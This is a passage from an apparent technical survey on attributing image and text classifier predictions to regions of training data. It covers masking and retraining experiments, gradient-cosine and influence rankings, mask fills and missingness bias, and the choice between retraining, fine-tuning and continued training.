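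The attributions don't match the test result here either. For the test point (0, 1), the attribution of the masked feature is 1.636, but masking it lowers the prediction by only 0.909. The rest of the prediction comes from negative attributions for the first feature, which disappear after refitting.

Even case 1 changes if the model has a constant term, as neural networks usually do. With an unpenalized constant and the training points (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 2) with label 2, the model predicts 1.571 for (0, 1). Masking the second feature of (0, 2) turns that point into (0, 0), still with label 2, which only the constant can fit. This removes the only information about x2 in the training data, yet the prediction for (0, 1) rises slightly, to 1.667, instead of going away.

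The results in case 3 are easy to misread. At (1, 0), the second feature is zero, so it contributed nothing to the original prediction, but the rise of 0.606 would suggest that the model had used it to hold the prediction down. The second feature supplied almost half of the original prediction at (3, 2), although the zero effect there would suggest that the model ignored it.

### Case 4: persistence

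A less costly alternative to retraining from scratch is continued training, which starts from the finished weights and takes further steps on the masked data. Each step changes a weight by −0.1 times the derivative of the quantity being minimised, where 0.1 is the step size. With the masked data of case 3, one step is

w1 → w1 − 0.1·(3·w1 − 4)

w2 → w2 − 0.1·w2 = 0.9·w2

After ten steps, the first weight is 1.316, which is 97% of the way to its new value. Only the penalty shrinks the second weight, by a tenth per step, so after ten steps it is still 0.909 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.317. It falls below 0.01 after 43 steps.

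| Test point | True value | Original model | Refitted from scratch | Ten further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.727 | 1.333 | 1.316 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.317 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2.545 | 1.333 | 1.950 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.583 |

*Predictions before and after masking the second feature of the second training point, with a penalty of 1.*

The last row shows that continued training doesn't always give a value between the other two. The first weight has already grown to compensate, while much of the old second weight remains, so the model partly counts the same thing twice.

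With no penalty, the original weights are (1, 1) and fit both training points exactly. On the masked data, the derivative for w2 is then zero, so continued training moves w1 to 2 and leaves w2 at 1. The prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1, and the prediction for (1, 2) rises from 3 to 4. Training from scratch has a related problem, because w2 also stays wherever it starts. A run that starts from zero weights ends at (2, 0), but one that starts with w2 at 0.3 ends at (2, 0.3). A small penalty barely changes this. At a penalty of 0.001 and the same step size, w2 would take about 6,900 steps to halve.

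Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, which studies how to make a trained model forget some of its training examples. The proof covers linear models with more weights than training examples and no penalty. Continued training on the remaining examples leaves the weights unchanged in every direction those examples don't cover, so the model still fits the examples it was meant to forget.

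They found the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When they retrained it from scratch without one of the ten classes, it misclassified every image of that class. When they instead continued training the original network without the class, it misclassified only 8.36% of them. They removed whole images with their labels, so this is evidence that learned information persists through continued training, but it doesn't show what happens when the labels are kept. In a deep network, the same weights process many different patterns, so training on other images can overwrite old information faster than in the two-feature model.

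The masked feature was the only nonzero value of x2 in the training data, so the original model could have learned its second weight only from it. But with continued training and no penalty, the prediction at (0, 1) is 1 both before and after masking. Someone who looked only at that prediction would naturally conclude that the masked feature had played no part in it.

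## Choosing which training regions to test

An experimenter can mask every training feature in turn in the two-feature model, but an image collection has too many regions to retrain a network for each one, let alone for every combination. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 × 32 pixels, so an 8 × 8 square fits into it in 625 positions, and the 50,000 training pictures contain about 31 million such squares. The experimenter therefore needs a short list of candidates, which can come from a person's hypothesis, the outlines of objects in the images, or training feature attribution.

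### Hypotheses and object outlines

Hypotheses often start from the network's mistakes. In an example from Bacha and George, a network that has mostly seen cows in grassy fields may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. After seeing several such errors, a researcher could suspect that the network relies on the grass and mask it in the training pictures. A hypothesis can also come from the training pictures themselves, for example if most pictures of one class carry the same photographer's watermark.

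A hypothesis of this kind covers a whole pattern, so the experimenter can mask every copy of the watermark at once. Masking one copy at a time would show almost no effect, because the other copies remain. But people can overlook patterns that a model relies on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed nothing odd when they read the training tweets that had most influenced a hate-speech classifier's errors. Further analysis showed that the classifier was reacting to "@", "is" and other tokens (words or punctuation marks) that have little to do with hate speech.

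Choosing regions from object outlines takes less imagination. Some datasets, such as Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. These divide a photograph into a few regions, such as a dog, a person and everything else. They don't separate out watermarks, shadows or parts of objects such as a snout, and they don't indicate which region to test first.

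### The gradient-cosine map

Bacha and George's method ranks both images and pixels, using only the finished network. It starts from the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_i be the gradient for training image i and g_t the gradient for the test image with its correct label. A small weight change along −g_i that lowers the loss on the training image by ε changes the test loss by about

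−ε · (g_i · g_t) / ‖g_i‖²

where g_i · g_t is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g_i‖ is the length of g_i. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the training image also lowers the test loss, and the image counts as helpful. If they point in opposite directions, the image is harmful. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(i, t) = (g_i · g_t) / (‖g_i‖ · ‖g_t‖)

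The score runs from −1 to 1. Bacha and George calculate it for every training image, sort the images by score, and look at the lowest-scoring ones to explain a mistake. When a network classified a sheep as a dog, the two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep.

The next step moves from images to pixels. The weights, the test image and the training label stay fixed, and the score is differentiated with respect to the pixels x_i of the training image:

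M = ∂S(i, t) / ∂x_i

A large positive or negative entry means a small change in the corresponding pixel would noticeably change the score. In the photograph of the dog and the sheep, the map highlighted the dog.

Raw maps are speckled, because the gradients of a deep network can change abruptly between two images that look identical. Bacha and George therefore use SmoothGrad, which here averages the maps of n noisy copies of the training image:

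M̄ = (1/n) · sum over k of ∂S(x_i + noise_k, t) / ∂x_i

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 5 to 20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies.

The maps depend on the test image. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog". The maps also depend on the type of network. A vision transformer, which cuts its input into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, produced maps with a visible pattern of squares, so the edges of a candidate region can't be placed more finely than those squares.

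Researchers can add up the scores on such a map within compact regions, like squares or object outlines, and test the region with the highest total. This is better than masking the brightest pixels one by one because a network can largely reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, as the bird pictures showed.

### The case against influence functions

The best-known alternative for ranking training images is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning:

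I(i, t) = −g_t · H⁻¹ g_i

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how the test loss would change if training image i counted slightly more and the weights settled at their new best values. Koh and Liang also differentiated influence with respect to the training pixels. Bacha and George trace pixelwise influence to that work. Koh and Liang used it to tamper with training images so that a network would make mistakes, not to explain predictions.

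Bacha and George had three reasons for preferring gradient cosine to influence functions. Influence functions require inverting the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. This is impractical for a network with millions of weights, and even approximations take a lot of computation. In an earlier comparison by Hanawa and colleagues, gradient cosine did best on three basic checks: whether the scores change when the weights are randomised, whether the top-ranked training images share the test image's class, and whether they share its subclass. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top-ranked images were often outliers or images with a high loss, which previous work had found tend to rank highly for many unrelated test images.

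Relative influence, a variant of influence meant to correct for outliers, divides a training image's influence by the size of the weight change that the image causes. If a large constant is added to the diagonal of the Hessian, its inverse becomes nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and relative influence ranks the training images as gradient cosine does, apart from the sign.

These reasons are weaker when the aim is to choose regions for retraining. Masking images that look relevant to a person won't necessarily change the answer, and an outlier may have a large effect because its loss is high. The cosine ignores the size of the gradient. If the test gradient is (1, 0) and two training images have gradients (0.01, 0) and (10, 10), their cosines are 1 and 0.71. The first image ranks higher, but an ordinary training step on the second would lower the test loss a thousand times as much.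 Since the ranking only proposes candidates, an experimenter can take some from each method.

Both methods also share the weakness of using a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, to estimate the effect of masking, which is a large change. In case 1 of the two-feature model, the informative training point is (0, 2) with label 2. If its second feature is b instead of 2, the prediction for the test point (0, 1) is 2b/(b² + 1). At b = 2 this is 0.8, with a slope of −0.24. Influence functions compute this slope exactly, but extrapolating it to b = 0, where the feature is masked, gives an increase of 0.48. Masking actually lowers the prediction by 0.8, to zero.

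In the same case, the unsmoothed gradient-cosine map is blank, even though one of the features supplied the whole prediction. The gradients for the training point and the test point have the same direction, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its derivative is zero for both features. Cosines in real networks will rarely be exactly 1, but an important region can still get a low score.

### Two experiments with planted shortcuts

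Bacha and George tested their maps on shortcuts they had planted. In the red-square experiment, they applied Grad-CAM to a test image of a sheep that the network had classified as a cow, and it mainly highlighted the sheep. They then ranked the training images by gradient cosine, and the top-ranked images showed sheep with the red square. The pixel maps for these images highlighted the square more than the animal, so they would have led someone who didn't know about the square to the right region.

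Comparing a training image with a test image can reveal something that the test image doesn't contain. A possible explanation comes from the weights of the last layer. Their gradient is the network's error (its probabilities minus the correct label) multiplied by the features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one. The cosine for these weights is the cosine between the two errors times the cosine between the two sets of features. With only two classes, the first factor is 1 for every training sheep. The second is lower if the training picture has strong features that the test picture lacks, such as those for a red square. Fading the square would make the two sets of features more similar and raise the score, so the square's pixels have large derivatives.

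A single planted square is limited evidence, because a map might highlight any bright red square, even if the network hadn't learned to use it. The second experiment varied how useful the shortcut was. Bacha and George took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and put a coloured patch in the lower right corner of some of the training images of dogs. They trained a small network from scratch for each of 17 proportions of patched dogs, from 0 to 100%, and tested each network on ordinary images and on images of ships with the same patch.

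As the proportion of training dogs with a patch rose, the networks soon began to classify the patched ships as dogs. They continued to recognise dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. For each proportion, Bacha and George also took five patched ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each, and measured what share of the top 10% of pixels in each map fell inside the patch. This share also rose with the proportion of patched dogs.

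The accuracy results are good evidence that the patches caused the errors, because the experiment was close to a retraining test in reverse: the experimenters added a region to the training data instead of masking it. The map results are weaker evidence because they come from 50 pairs of images per proportion, and some of the increase could have occurred because more of the training dogs had a patch to highlight. Comparing maps only for training images with a patch would rule that out. The patch was also visible in the test ships, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed it, unlike the red square.

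### Finding candidates in text

Text makes it easier to check whether a method finds a known shortcut, because each token is already a separate region. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10". They fine-tuned a BERT language model on 5,000 reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative, and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. Before looking for the shortcut, they confirmed that the model used the ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with 10 minus the rating changed 34%.

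For each test review, they ranked the training reviews either by relative influence or by how similar the model's internal representation of each was to that of the test review. They then scored the tokens in the top and bottom 10% of training reviews using three methods. For the first two, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, they took the top token from each review and counted which tokens came up most often. The third was a simple word-based classifier trained to tell the most influential reviews from the least influential. A method succeeded on a test review if a number from 1 to 10 was among its top five tokens.

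| How training reviews were ranked | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 84 | 53 | 99 |
| Relative influence | 98 | 78 | 48 |

*Percentage of test reviews for which each combination found the rating, from Pezeshkpour and colleagues.*

Choosing tokens at random would have succeeded 1.7% of the time. Ordinary feature attribution on the test review, without training data, reached 64% with gradients and 78% with Integrated Gradients. The best combinations clearly improved on both results, but two of the six did worse than Integrated Gradients alone.

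The best combination also depended on the shortcut. In another task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it tended to predict yes when the two shared many words. Relative influence with plain gradients, which had found 98% of the ratings, did worst of the four combinations tested, with a success rate of 37.9%. Similarity with Integrated Gradients did best, at 80.9%. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't tell in advance which combination will work, and that is a reason to gather candidates from more than one.

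Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to identify planted shortcuts from the methods' output. The students succeeded 3.7% of the time with influential training reviews alone, 31.6% with highlighted test reviews and 47.0% with highlighted training reviews. The study was small, but it suggests that highlighting helps people see what training examples have in common. The method needs test examples on which the shortcut affects the model, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider finding these the biggest difficulty.

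### DualXDA

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *DualXDA*, produce heatmaps for the training image and the test image together. They keep the network up to its last layer and replace that layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of training examples. If f_i and f_t are the features of the training and test images, the output for class c is approximately

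sum over i of λ_ic · (f_i · f_t)

Each term is the score of one training image. The fitted coefficient λ_ic is positive or zero for images of class c and negative or zero for the rest. It is exactly zero for many images, which keeps the list of influential ones short. Layer-wise relevance propagation then divides each score among the pixels. It works backwards through the network, once to the test image and once to the training image, keeping the total roughly constant from layer to layer.

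In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a wolf. An ordinary heatmap showed the ears and fur as evidence for "wolf" but the eyes and snout as evidence against it. The training images that counted most strongly against "wolf" were all foxes, and the paired heatmaps highlighted the eyes and snout in both the foxes and the wolf. This suggests masking the faces of the training foxes, retraining, and checking whether the wolf output rises.

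Yolcu and colleagues also compared nine ways of ranking training images. In a test with a planted shortcut in animal photographs, their own ranking got a perfect score. A related method that also replaces the last layer got 0.2, and all the others, including gradient cosine, failed almost completely. This is a reason not to rely on Bacha and George's ranking alone, although Yolcu and colleagues were evaluating their own method and had compressed the gradients in their version of gradient cosine to save memory. The comparison did not cover the heatmaps.

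DualXDA can miss problems like the red square. If a feature responds only to the square, it is zero for a test sheep without one, so it adds nothing to f_i · f_t or to the square's score in the training heatmap. Gradient cosine can still detect the square because the feature changes the length of f_i. DualXDA also treats the earlier layers as fixed, so its scores leave out how the training region affected those layers.

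The only ablation in the paper by Yolcu and colleagues changed the test image. Removing the upper arc of a handwritten 2 reduced the scores of three training digits with a similar arc by about 67%, and those of two training digits without it by about 51%. Yolcu and colleagues did not mask the training digits and retrain, so the result is not evidence that the training heatmaps predict the effect of retraining.

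### Testing a region chosen by its gradient

A high gradient score is a reason to test a region, but the test must be able to contradict the score. Bacha and George's numerical check takes one further training step on a masked image, so it relies on much the same gradients as the score, whereas a full retraining on masked data does not use the score.

Some of the highest scores among 31 million squares will be high partly because of noise or errors in the approximation, so the actual effects are likely to be smaller than the scores suggest. Retraining for many regions and reporting the one with the largest effect is likely to overstate that effect too. If 20 regions have no effect and each is tested independently with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It is better to choose a short list of regions and predict the direction of each effect before retraining,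 then repeat any positive result with new seeds.

The control region should come from the same training images as the region under test. Attributing a prediction to a training region involves two claims, that certain images matter and that a certain part of them matters. If the control mask is applied to randomly chosen images instead, the results could differ simply because the attributed images matter more, regardless of which part is masked. When both masks are applied to the same images, both runs use the same images and labels, so a difference has to come from which part was masked. Because training data can be redundant, both masks may need to cover many images at once.

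The control region should also contain about as much detail as the highlighted one. Bacha and George cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heatmap methods give similar maps even after the network's weights are randomised. Such maps depend more on the image than on the network. With a map like this, comparing a highlighted face with a patch of empty sky would mainly show that faces carry more information than sky.

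Training photographs that contain two objects, such as a dog and a person, allow a stricter comparison. The experimenter can mask the dog in one set of training runs and the person in another, then record the outputs for a test dog and a test person. If the maps are right, masking each object should have the larger effect on the test image of the same kind of object, a pattern that general damage from masking would not produce.

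Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked their hate-speech candidates without using gradients, by masking tokens in test tweets. Masking "white" in tweets that contained it changed 33.3% of predictions, and masking "@" changed 10.5%, compared with 1.8% for a random control token. This confirms that the classifier reacts to those tokens, but it doesn't show which training tweets caused this, because they masked only test tweets.

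The short list should also include some regions with low scores. Masking only the top regions can expose false alarms but not regions that the map missed, as happened with the feature in case 1 whose map was blank.

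## Masking a region without adding a new signal

Once the experimenter has a short list of regions, they erase the content of those regions from the training images. Most image networks need a complete rectangle of numbers, so the experimenter has to replace the erased pixels with other values. The network will learn from those values too, so a careless mask can change the network's answer for reasons unrelated to the region.

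### Deletion and insertion

Deletion masks the region under test and keeps the rest of the image, to test whether the network gives the same answer without the region. Insertion masks everything except the region, to test whether the region is enough by itself. The results can differ greatly when the data are redundant. In the two-feature model with two copies of the informative training point, masking one copy lowers the prediction from 0.889 to 0.8. Masking everything except that copy also gives 0.8, compared with 0 when everything is masked. That copy's effect is therefore 0.089 by deletion and 0.8 by insertion.

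The drawback of insertion is that it masks most of the image. Bacha and George used it to check their maps on CIFAR-10, replacing all but the top-scored pixels of a training image with the dataset mean. Keeping 10% of the pixels left only about 100 of 1,024. They took a single training step on each masked image, but in a full retraining the network would have to learn from many nearly blank images and then be tested on a complete one.

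Deleting a small region barely changes the training set, so deletion is the better default. Insertion is worth the extra runs when deletion shows no effect and the experimenter suspects redundancy. If insertion has an effect, the region can teach the network something relevant, but the original model may have learned it elsewhere.

### How many images to mask

Masking a region in one training image is the right test for a claim about that image, but in a training set of thousands, the effect will usually be too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds.

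Masking the most influential images tests an attribution more directly. The experimenter uses the ranking to choose the images and the map to choose a part of each, then masks that part in all of them. But the ranking may miss some images with the same content, and these unmasked images can still hide an effect.

Masking the feature in every image that shows it closes this gap, but someone has to find every copy, including those in other classes. If a few cow pictures carry the same watermark as the sheep pictures, they weaken the link between the watermark and the sheep label. Masking only the sheep pictures would remove the evidence for that link and leave the evidence against it. Masking every copy also tests a claim about the feature in general rather than about particular images.

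Training programs often resize and crop pictures as they load them. The experimenter should mask the stored picture before these steps, because resizing blends some of the region's colour into the pixels just outside it.

### What to put in the region

Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution relies on assumptions. One is the choice of reference that stands for "absent", such as zeros, the average of the data, another training example or a blurred copy of the image. The result of retraining likewise depends on what replaces the masked region. Replacing a red square with grey changes the training data differently from replacing it with grass, so a report of an effect has to state which replacement it used.

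The masked region is usually filled with the dataset mean. Training programs normally subtract the mean from every image, so a mean-coloured pixel enters the network as zero. This fill contains no information about what it replaced, but it leaves a flat patch with sharp edges. Using a random colour for each image removes the constant colour but not the flatness or the edges. Filling the region with noise, using a random colour for each pixel, removes the flatness but adds a speckle that is just as recognisable.

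Blur blends in better with the surroundings but may not erase the content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly identify the classes by eye. Blur might suit a claim about fine detail, such as the lettering in a watermark, but not one about colour, because a blurred red square is still red.

Filling the masked region with neighbouring texture avoids a sharp edge. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi set each masked pixel along the edge to the average of its known neighbours, then move inwards one ring at a time. The ROAD benchmark's blended fill uses a similar idea. This works well for small regions but would leave a smooth smear in a large one. If the mask is too tight, the fill also picks up colour from the rim of the object.

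Filling the region with generated content usually looks the most natural. To remove objects from photographs, *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) widens each object's outline slightly and has a second network paint plausible background into the hole. But such a network may paint the missing content back in. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator might redraw because a snout is the most likely thing to be there. *Shape-guided Object Inpainting* (2022) shows that a network can generate a whole object from the background alone. Generated fills are therefore safer for things that don't belong in the scene, like a watermark, and the experimenter should check the results before training on them.

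### Evidence on fills and architectures

Most of the evidence on how to fill masked regions comes from masking the test images of trained networks. Jain and colleagues removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and found errors caused by the fill rather than the loss of content, which they call missingness bias. As they blacked out more squares at random, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the image black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. Filling the squares with the mean colour, random colours or noise gave much the same result. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it, and some of that improvement may have come from the content the blur left behind.

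Vision transformers make it possible to mask a region without a fill. They process an image as a list of squares, so Jain and colleagues dropped the masked squares from the list. The transformer then mostly kept its original answer or chose a related class. Blacking out the squares worked less well than dropping them, but it still affected the transformer much less than the ResNet.

In 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi applied a similar idea to convolutional networks such as ResNets, which compute each value in a layer from a small window of the previous layer. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask from layer to layer. It discards values whose window lies entirely inside the mask and pads the mask's inner edge with neighbouring values, so that filters don't react to an artificial edge. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16 × 16 squares in random order and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy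 across all the amounts removed. Average accuracy was about 18% when the squares were filled with black, 24% with grey and 58% with layer masking.

Missingness bias remains a problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Filling the masked parts with something other than black gave inconsistent results across their datasets. Their remedy is a small linear correction to the network's outputs on masked inputs. This doesn't help in the training-region test, because the test image has no mask and any harm from the masks is already in the weights.

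These experiments show that no common fill is neutral, but they don't measure the effect of masking only the training images. Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, and masking then changed its predictions much less often. A network can evidently learn to work around randomly placed masks.

### How a mask misleads

A mask that follows an object's outline leaves the outline visible. A network can still learn a sheep's shape from a sheep-shaped grey hole, so the measured effect of masking the sheep would be too small.

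Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this kind of leakage on test images. They covered each object with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved them to the opposite corners, which broke up the shape but kept the masked area the same. The exact mask normally lowers accuracy more because it hides the whole object. For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference in accuracy between the two masks was much smaller with a black or grey fill than with layer masking, which suggests that the network recognised these objects by the outline of the mask.

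The fill colour probably helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. It can also cause errors. With a black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Training with random grey patches made a ResNet-50 much more accurate on masked images, but the model still relied on mask shape for some classes.

Masking an object with a rectangle hides its outline but also covers some background, a trade-off that *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes for objects in video. The rectangle can also cover a neighbouring object that the experimenter wants to keep. If the rectangle's size varies with the object, it still reveals the object's size, so one fixed size is better where the regions allow it.

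A grey patch that occurs in only one class can become a new shortcut, as the red square did. A less conspicuous fill lowers the risk, but any fill with its own regular texture could also become a shortcut.

When the mask covers the whole object but the label stays, the network can shift its reliance to the background, as in case 3 of the two-feature model. According to *Shape-guided Object Inpainting*, Xiao and colleagues found that networks could reach over 70% test accuracy with the foreground objects masked. If reliance shifts this way, the measured effect of masking whole sheep would combine the loss of the animals with a stronger reliance on their backgrounds. Extra runs that drop the masked pictures and their labels help to separate the two.

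### Masked training, intact test image

Because the test image stays whole, retraining doesn't remove the mismatch between training and test images here, as it does in ROAR.

Fong and Vedaldi studied this mismatch in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) to find out whether masking can improve a classifier. They divided each ImageNet training picture into 16 squares, filled random squares with the mean colour, and tested the networks on whole pictures. These networks were mostly less accurate than networks trained without masks, even when half the training pictures were whole.

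The outcome changed when each picture appeared twice in its batch, once masked and once whole. With half the squares masked on average, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.40% to 77.02%, while the accuracy of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, fell from 57.34% to 56.59%. Untargeted masks can thus raise or lower accuracy on whole images, depending on the network and the training procedure.

These changes in average accuracy are small, and the masks were random, so the network could learn from different parts of the pictures. In the training-region test, a fixed mask hides the same pixels throughout training, often in only one class, and could have a larger effect on a single answer.

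### A mark in 300 of 1,000 pictures

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of sheep and 1,000 of cows, each 224 × 224 pixels. In 300 of the sheep pictures, a photographer's mark of 40 × 40 pixels appears in the lower right corner. The test picture shows a cow with the same mark, and the original model classifies it as a sheep. The experimenter measures the sheep logit minus the cow logit for this picture, and predicts that masking the mark in training will lower it. The mark covers only 3.2% of a picture, so masking it leaves the animals visible and their labels correct.

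The test mask is a grey square that exactly covers the mark. The control mask is a grey square of the same size in the lower left corner of the same 300 pictures, which leaves the mark visible. In the balanced runs, the experimenter also puts grey squares in the same corner of 300 randomly chosen cow pictures, so that 30% of the pictures in each class have a grey square.

| Training runs | Grey squares on sheep | Grey squares on cows | Mark visible | Output on test cow |
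|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | none | none | yes | +2.0 |
| Test mask | 300, over the mark | none | no | −0.4 |
| Control mask | 300, lower left | none | yes | +1.5 |
| Balanced test mask | 300, over the mark | 300, lower right | no | −1.6 |
| Balanced control mask | 300, lower left | 300, lower left | yes | +1.9 |

*A matched-mask design. The outputs are invented and stand for averages over many seeds.*

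The test mask lowers the output by 2.4 compared with masking nothing. This difference includes both the effect of losing the mark and the effects of adding the grey squares.

The output is 1.9 lower with the test mask than with the control mask. Both sets of runs have 300 equal grey squares on the same sheep pictures, so the difference can't come from the amount of masking, the choice of pictures, or general harm from training on masked images.

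This comparison can still understate the effect of the mark. In the control runs, the mark and a grey square always appear together, so the network may rely partly on the square and respond less to a test cow that has only the mark. In the test runs, the grey squares are in the corner where the mark appears in the test picture, so a network that has learned to associate a square there with sheep may react to the edges of the mark and still output "sheep".

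Spreading the squares evenly over both classes removes these problems, because a grey square no longer predicts the label. The output is 3.5 lower with the balanced test mask than with the balanced control mask, and this difference is the best estimate of the mark's effect. If the output had fallen with the plain test mask but not with the balanced one, the likely cause would have been the link between grey squares and sheep rather than the loss of the mark.

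Balancing matters even more for a test sheep without the mark. In the original data, 700 sheep and 1,000 cows have no mark, so a network that used only the mark would give an unmarked picture a 41% chance of showing a sheep. After the plain test mask, the same 700 sheep and 1,000 cows have no grey square, and the chance is still 41%. The measured effect would be zero because the square has replaced the mark as a shortcut. With balanced masks, 700 pictures of each class have no square, and the chance rises to 50%.

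The design doesn't rule out other features the 300 pictures share. If the photographer took them all at one farm, the farm stays visible in every run, and a network could learn from it once the mark is gone. The experimenter also needs to check the choice of grey, and can do so by repeating the two balanced sets of runs with neighbouring texture as the fill.

With a vision transformer, the experimenter could drop the masked squares from the input instead of filling them. A 40-pixel mark overlaps three or four of the network's 16-pixel squares in each direction, so each side of the mask grows to 48 or 64 pixels. The control mask has to grow by the same amount.

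## Retraining from scratch, from a pretrained start, or by further steps

After masking the images, the experimenter must choose whether to start training from random weights, pretrained weights, or the original model's final weights. This choice can change the compute required by a factor of thousands, and it also changes what a result means.

### Starting from random weights

To retrain from scratch, the experimenter draws new random weights and trains on the masked images with the original settings and number of passes. Each run takes as much computation as the original training.

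In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind on language models, removing whole sentences instead of image regions. They chose a property of text, such as reflexive pronouns, and trained two models from the same random weights, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. They then tested both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full collection gives the correct sentence the higher probability, it probably learned the difference from the removed sentences.

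The result shows what the training procedure needs to produce the answer. Reading it as what the original model relied on is a mistake, as in the example of the wooden fence.

Random weights are also the wrong starting point if the original model began from pretrained ones. A network trained on only 2,000 pictures of sheep and cows will probably be much weaker than one that learned from ImageNet first, and may use different features. The experiment would then measure how the mask affects a different training procedure from the one that produced the original model. A faithful repetition would have to include the pretraining.

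### Fine-tuning again from the same pretrained weights

Retraining takes less computation if the experimenter loads the same pretrained weights that the original model started from and repeats only the fine-tuning, on the masked pictures. If the original training added a new last layer with random weights, each new run does so too.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, and a common pretraining schedule goes through them 90 times, processing about 115 million pictures, counting repeats. Fine-tuning on 2,000 pictures for five passes, the number of passes Bacha and George used on Pascal VOC, processes 10,000. The photographer's mark example had five sets of runs, so using 20 seeds for each set would make 100 runs, which together would take less than 1% of the computation for pretraining.

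Fine-tuning also tends to keep the new network close to the original, because both start from the same pretrained weights and change only slightly. Most of the image features they detect come from pretraining, so fewer unrelated differences between them can obscure the effect of the mask.

However, pretraining may already have taught the network the feature in the masked region. Masking the wool of every sheep in the fine-tuning pictures doesn't make the network unable to detect wool, because ImageNet contains woolly animals too. The two-feature model can show how much this matters. Suppose the penalty pulls w2 towards a pretrained value p instead of towards 0. With the informative point (0, 2) and label 2, the fitted weight is (4 + p)/5, and after masking it is p. Masking therefore lowers the prediction for the test point (0, 1) by

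0.8 × (1 − p).

Without pretraining, p is 0 and the drop is 0.8, as in case 1. With p = 0.9, the drop is only 0.08, although the original prediction of 0.98 still comes entirely from the second feature. The small drop shows only that fine-tuning added little to what the model had already learned about that feature, not that the model hardly uses it.

This problem is smaller for shortcuts that exist only in the fine-tuning data. A pretrained network may well detect red squares, but the link between red squares and sheep has to come from the fine-tuning pictures, so masking the squares removes it.

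An experimenter can check whether pretraining supplied a feature by leaving the pretrained network unchanged and training a simple linear classifier on its outputs to separate pictures that have the feature from pictures that don't. If the classifier works on new pictures, the network could already detect the feature before fine-tuning. The check doesn't show whether pretraining also linked the feature to the label.

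### Continued training of the original model

In continued training, the experimenter trains one copy of the original model further on the masked images and another on the unmasked images, for the same number of steps, then compares their outputs. The unmasked run is necessary because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so extra training changes the output even when nothing is masked.

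Wei and colleagues make the same comparison, leaving out single examples, when they have only the finished model. This is common because many developers publish their finished weights and others then examine the models. Someone with weights saved during training could instead trace how the examples affected the model as it trained.

Wei and colleagues averaged each result over 100 seeds, which set the order of the training examples. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. On some datasets, subtracting the result of the run on the full data left an error that varied from pass to pass. They got cleaner results by leaving out many examples in turn and subtracting the average result of those runs. The equivalent in a test of regions would be subtracting the average over several control masks.

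Continued training can take as little as a few steps per run, and it measures how easily the finished model changes once the region is masked. An unchanged answer does not prove that the region played no part, because continued training need not erase what the network learned from it. In the two-feature model, the weight learned from the masked feature shrank only because of the penalty, and without a penalty it stayed at its old value.

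Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found similar persistence in image networks. In some photographs of benign skin lesions, a coloured patch lay beside the lesion, and a network learned to use these patches. In a few of the photographs, they covered the patches with clean skin from elsewhere in the same image, then fine-tuned the trained network on the edited photographs.

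| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 cleaned pictures | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned pictures | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent on skin-lesion photographs, from Yang and colleagues.*

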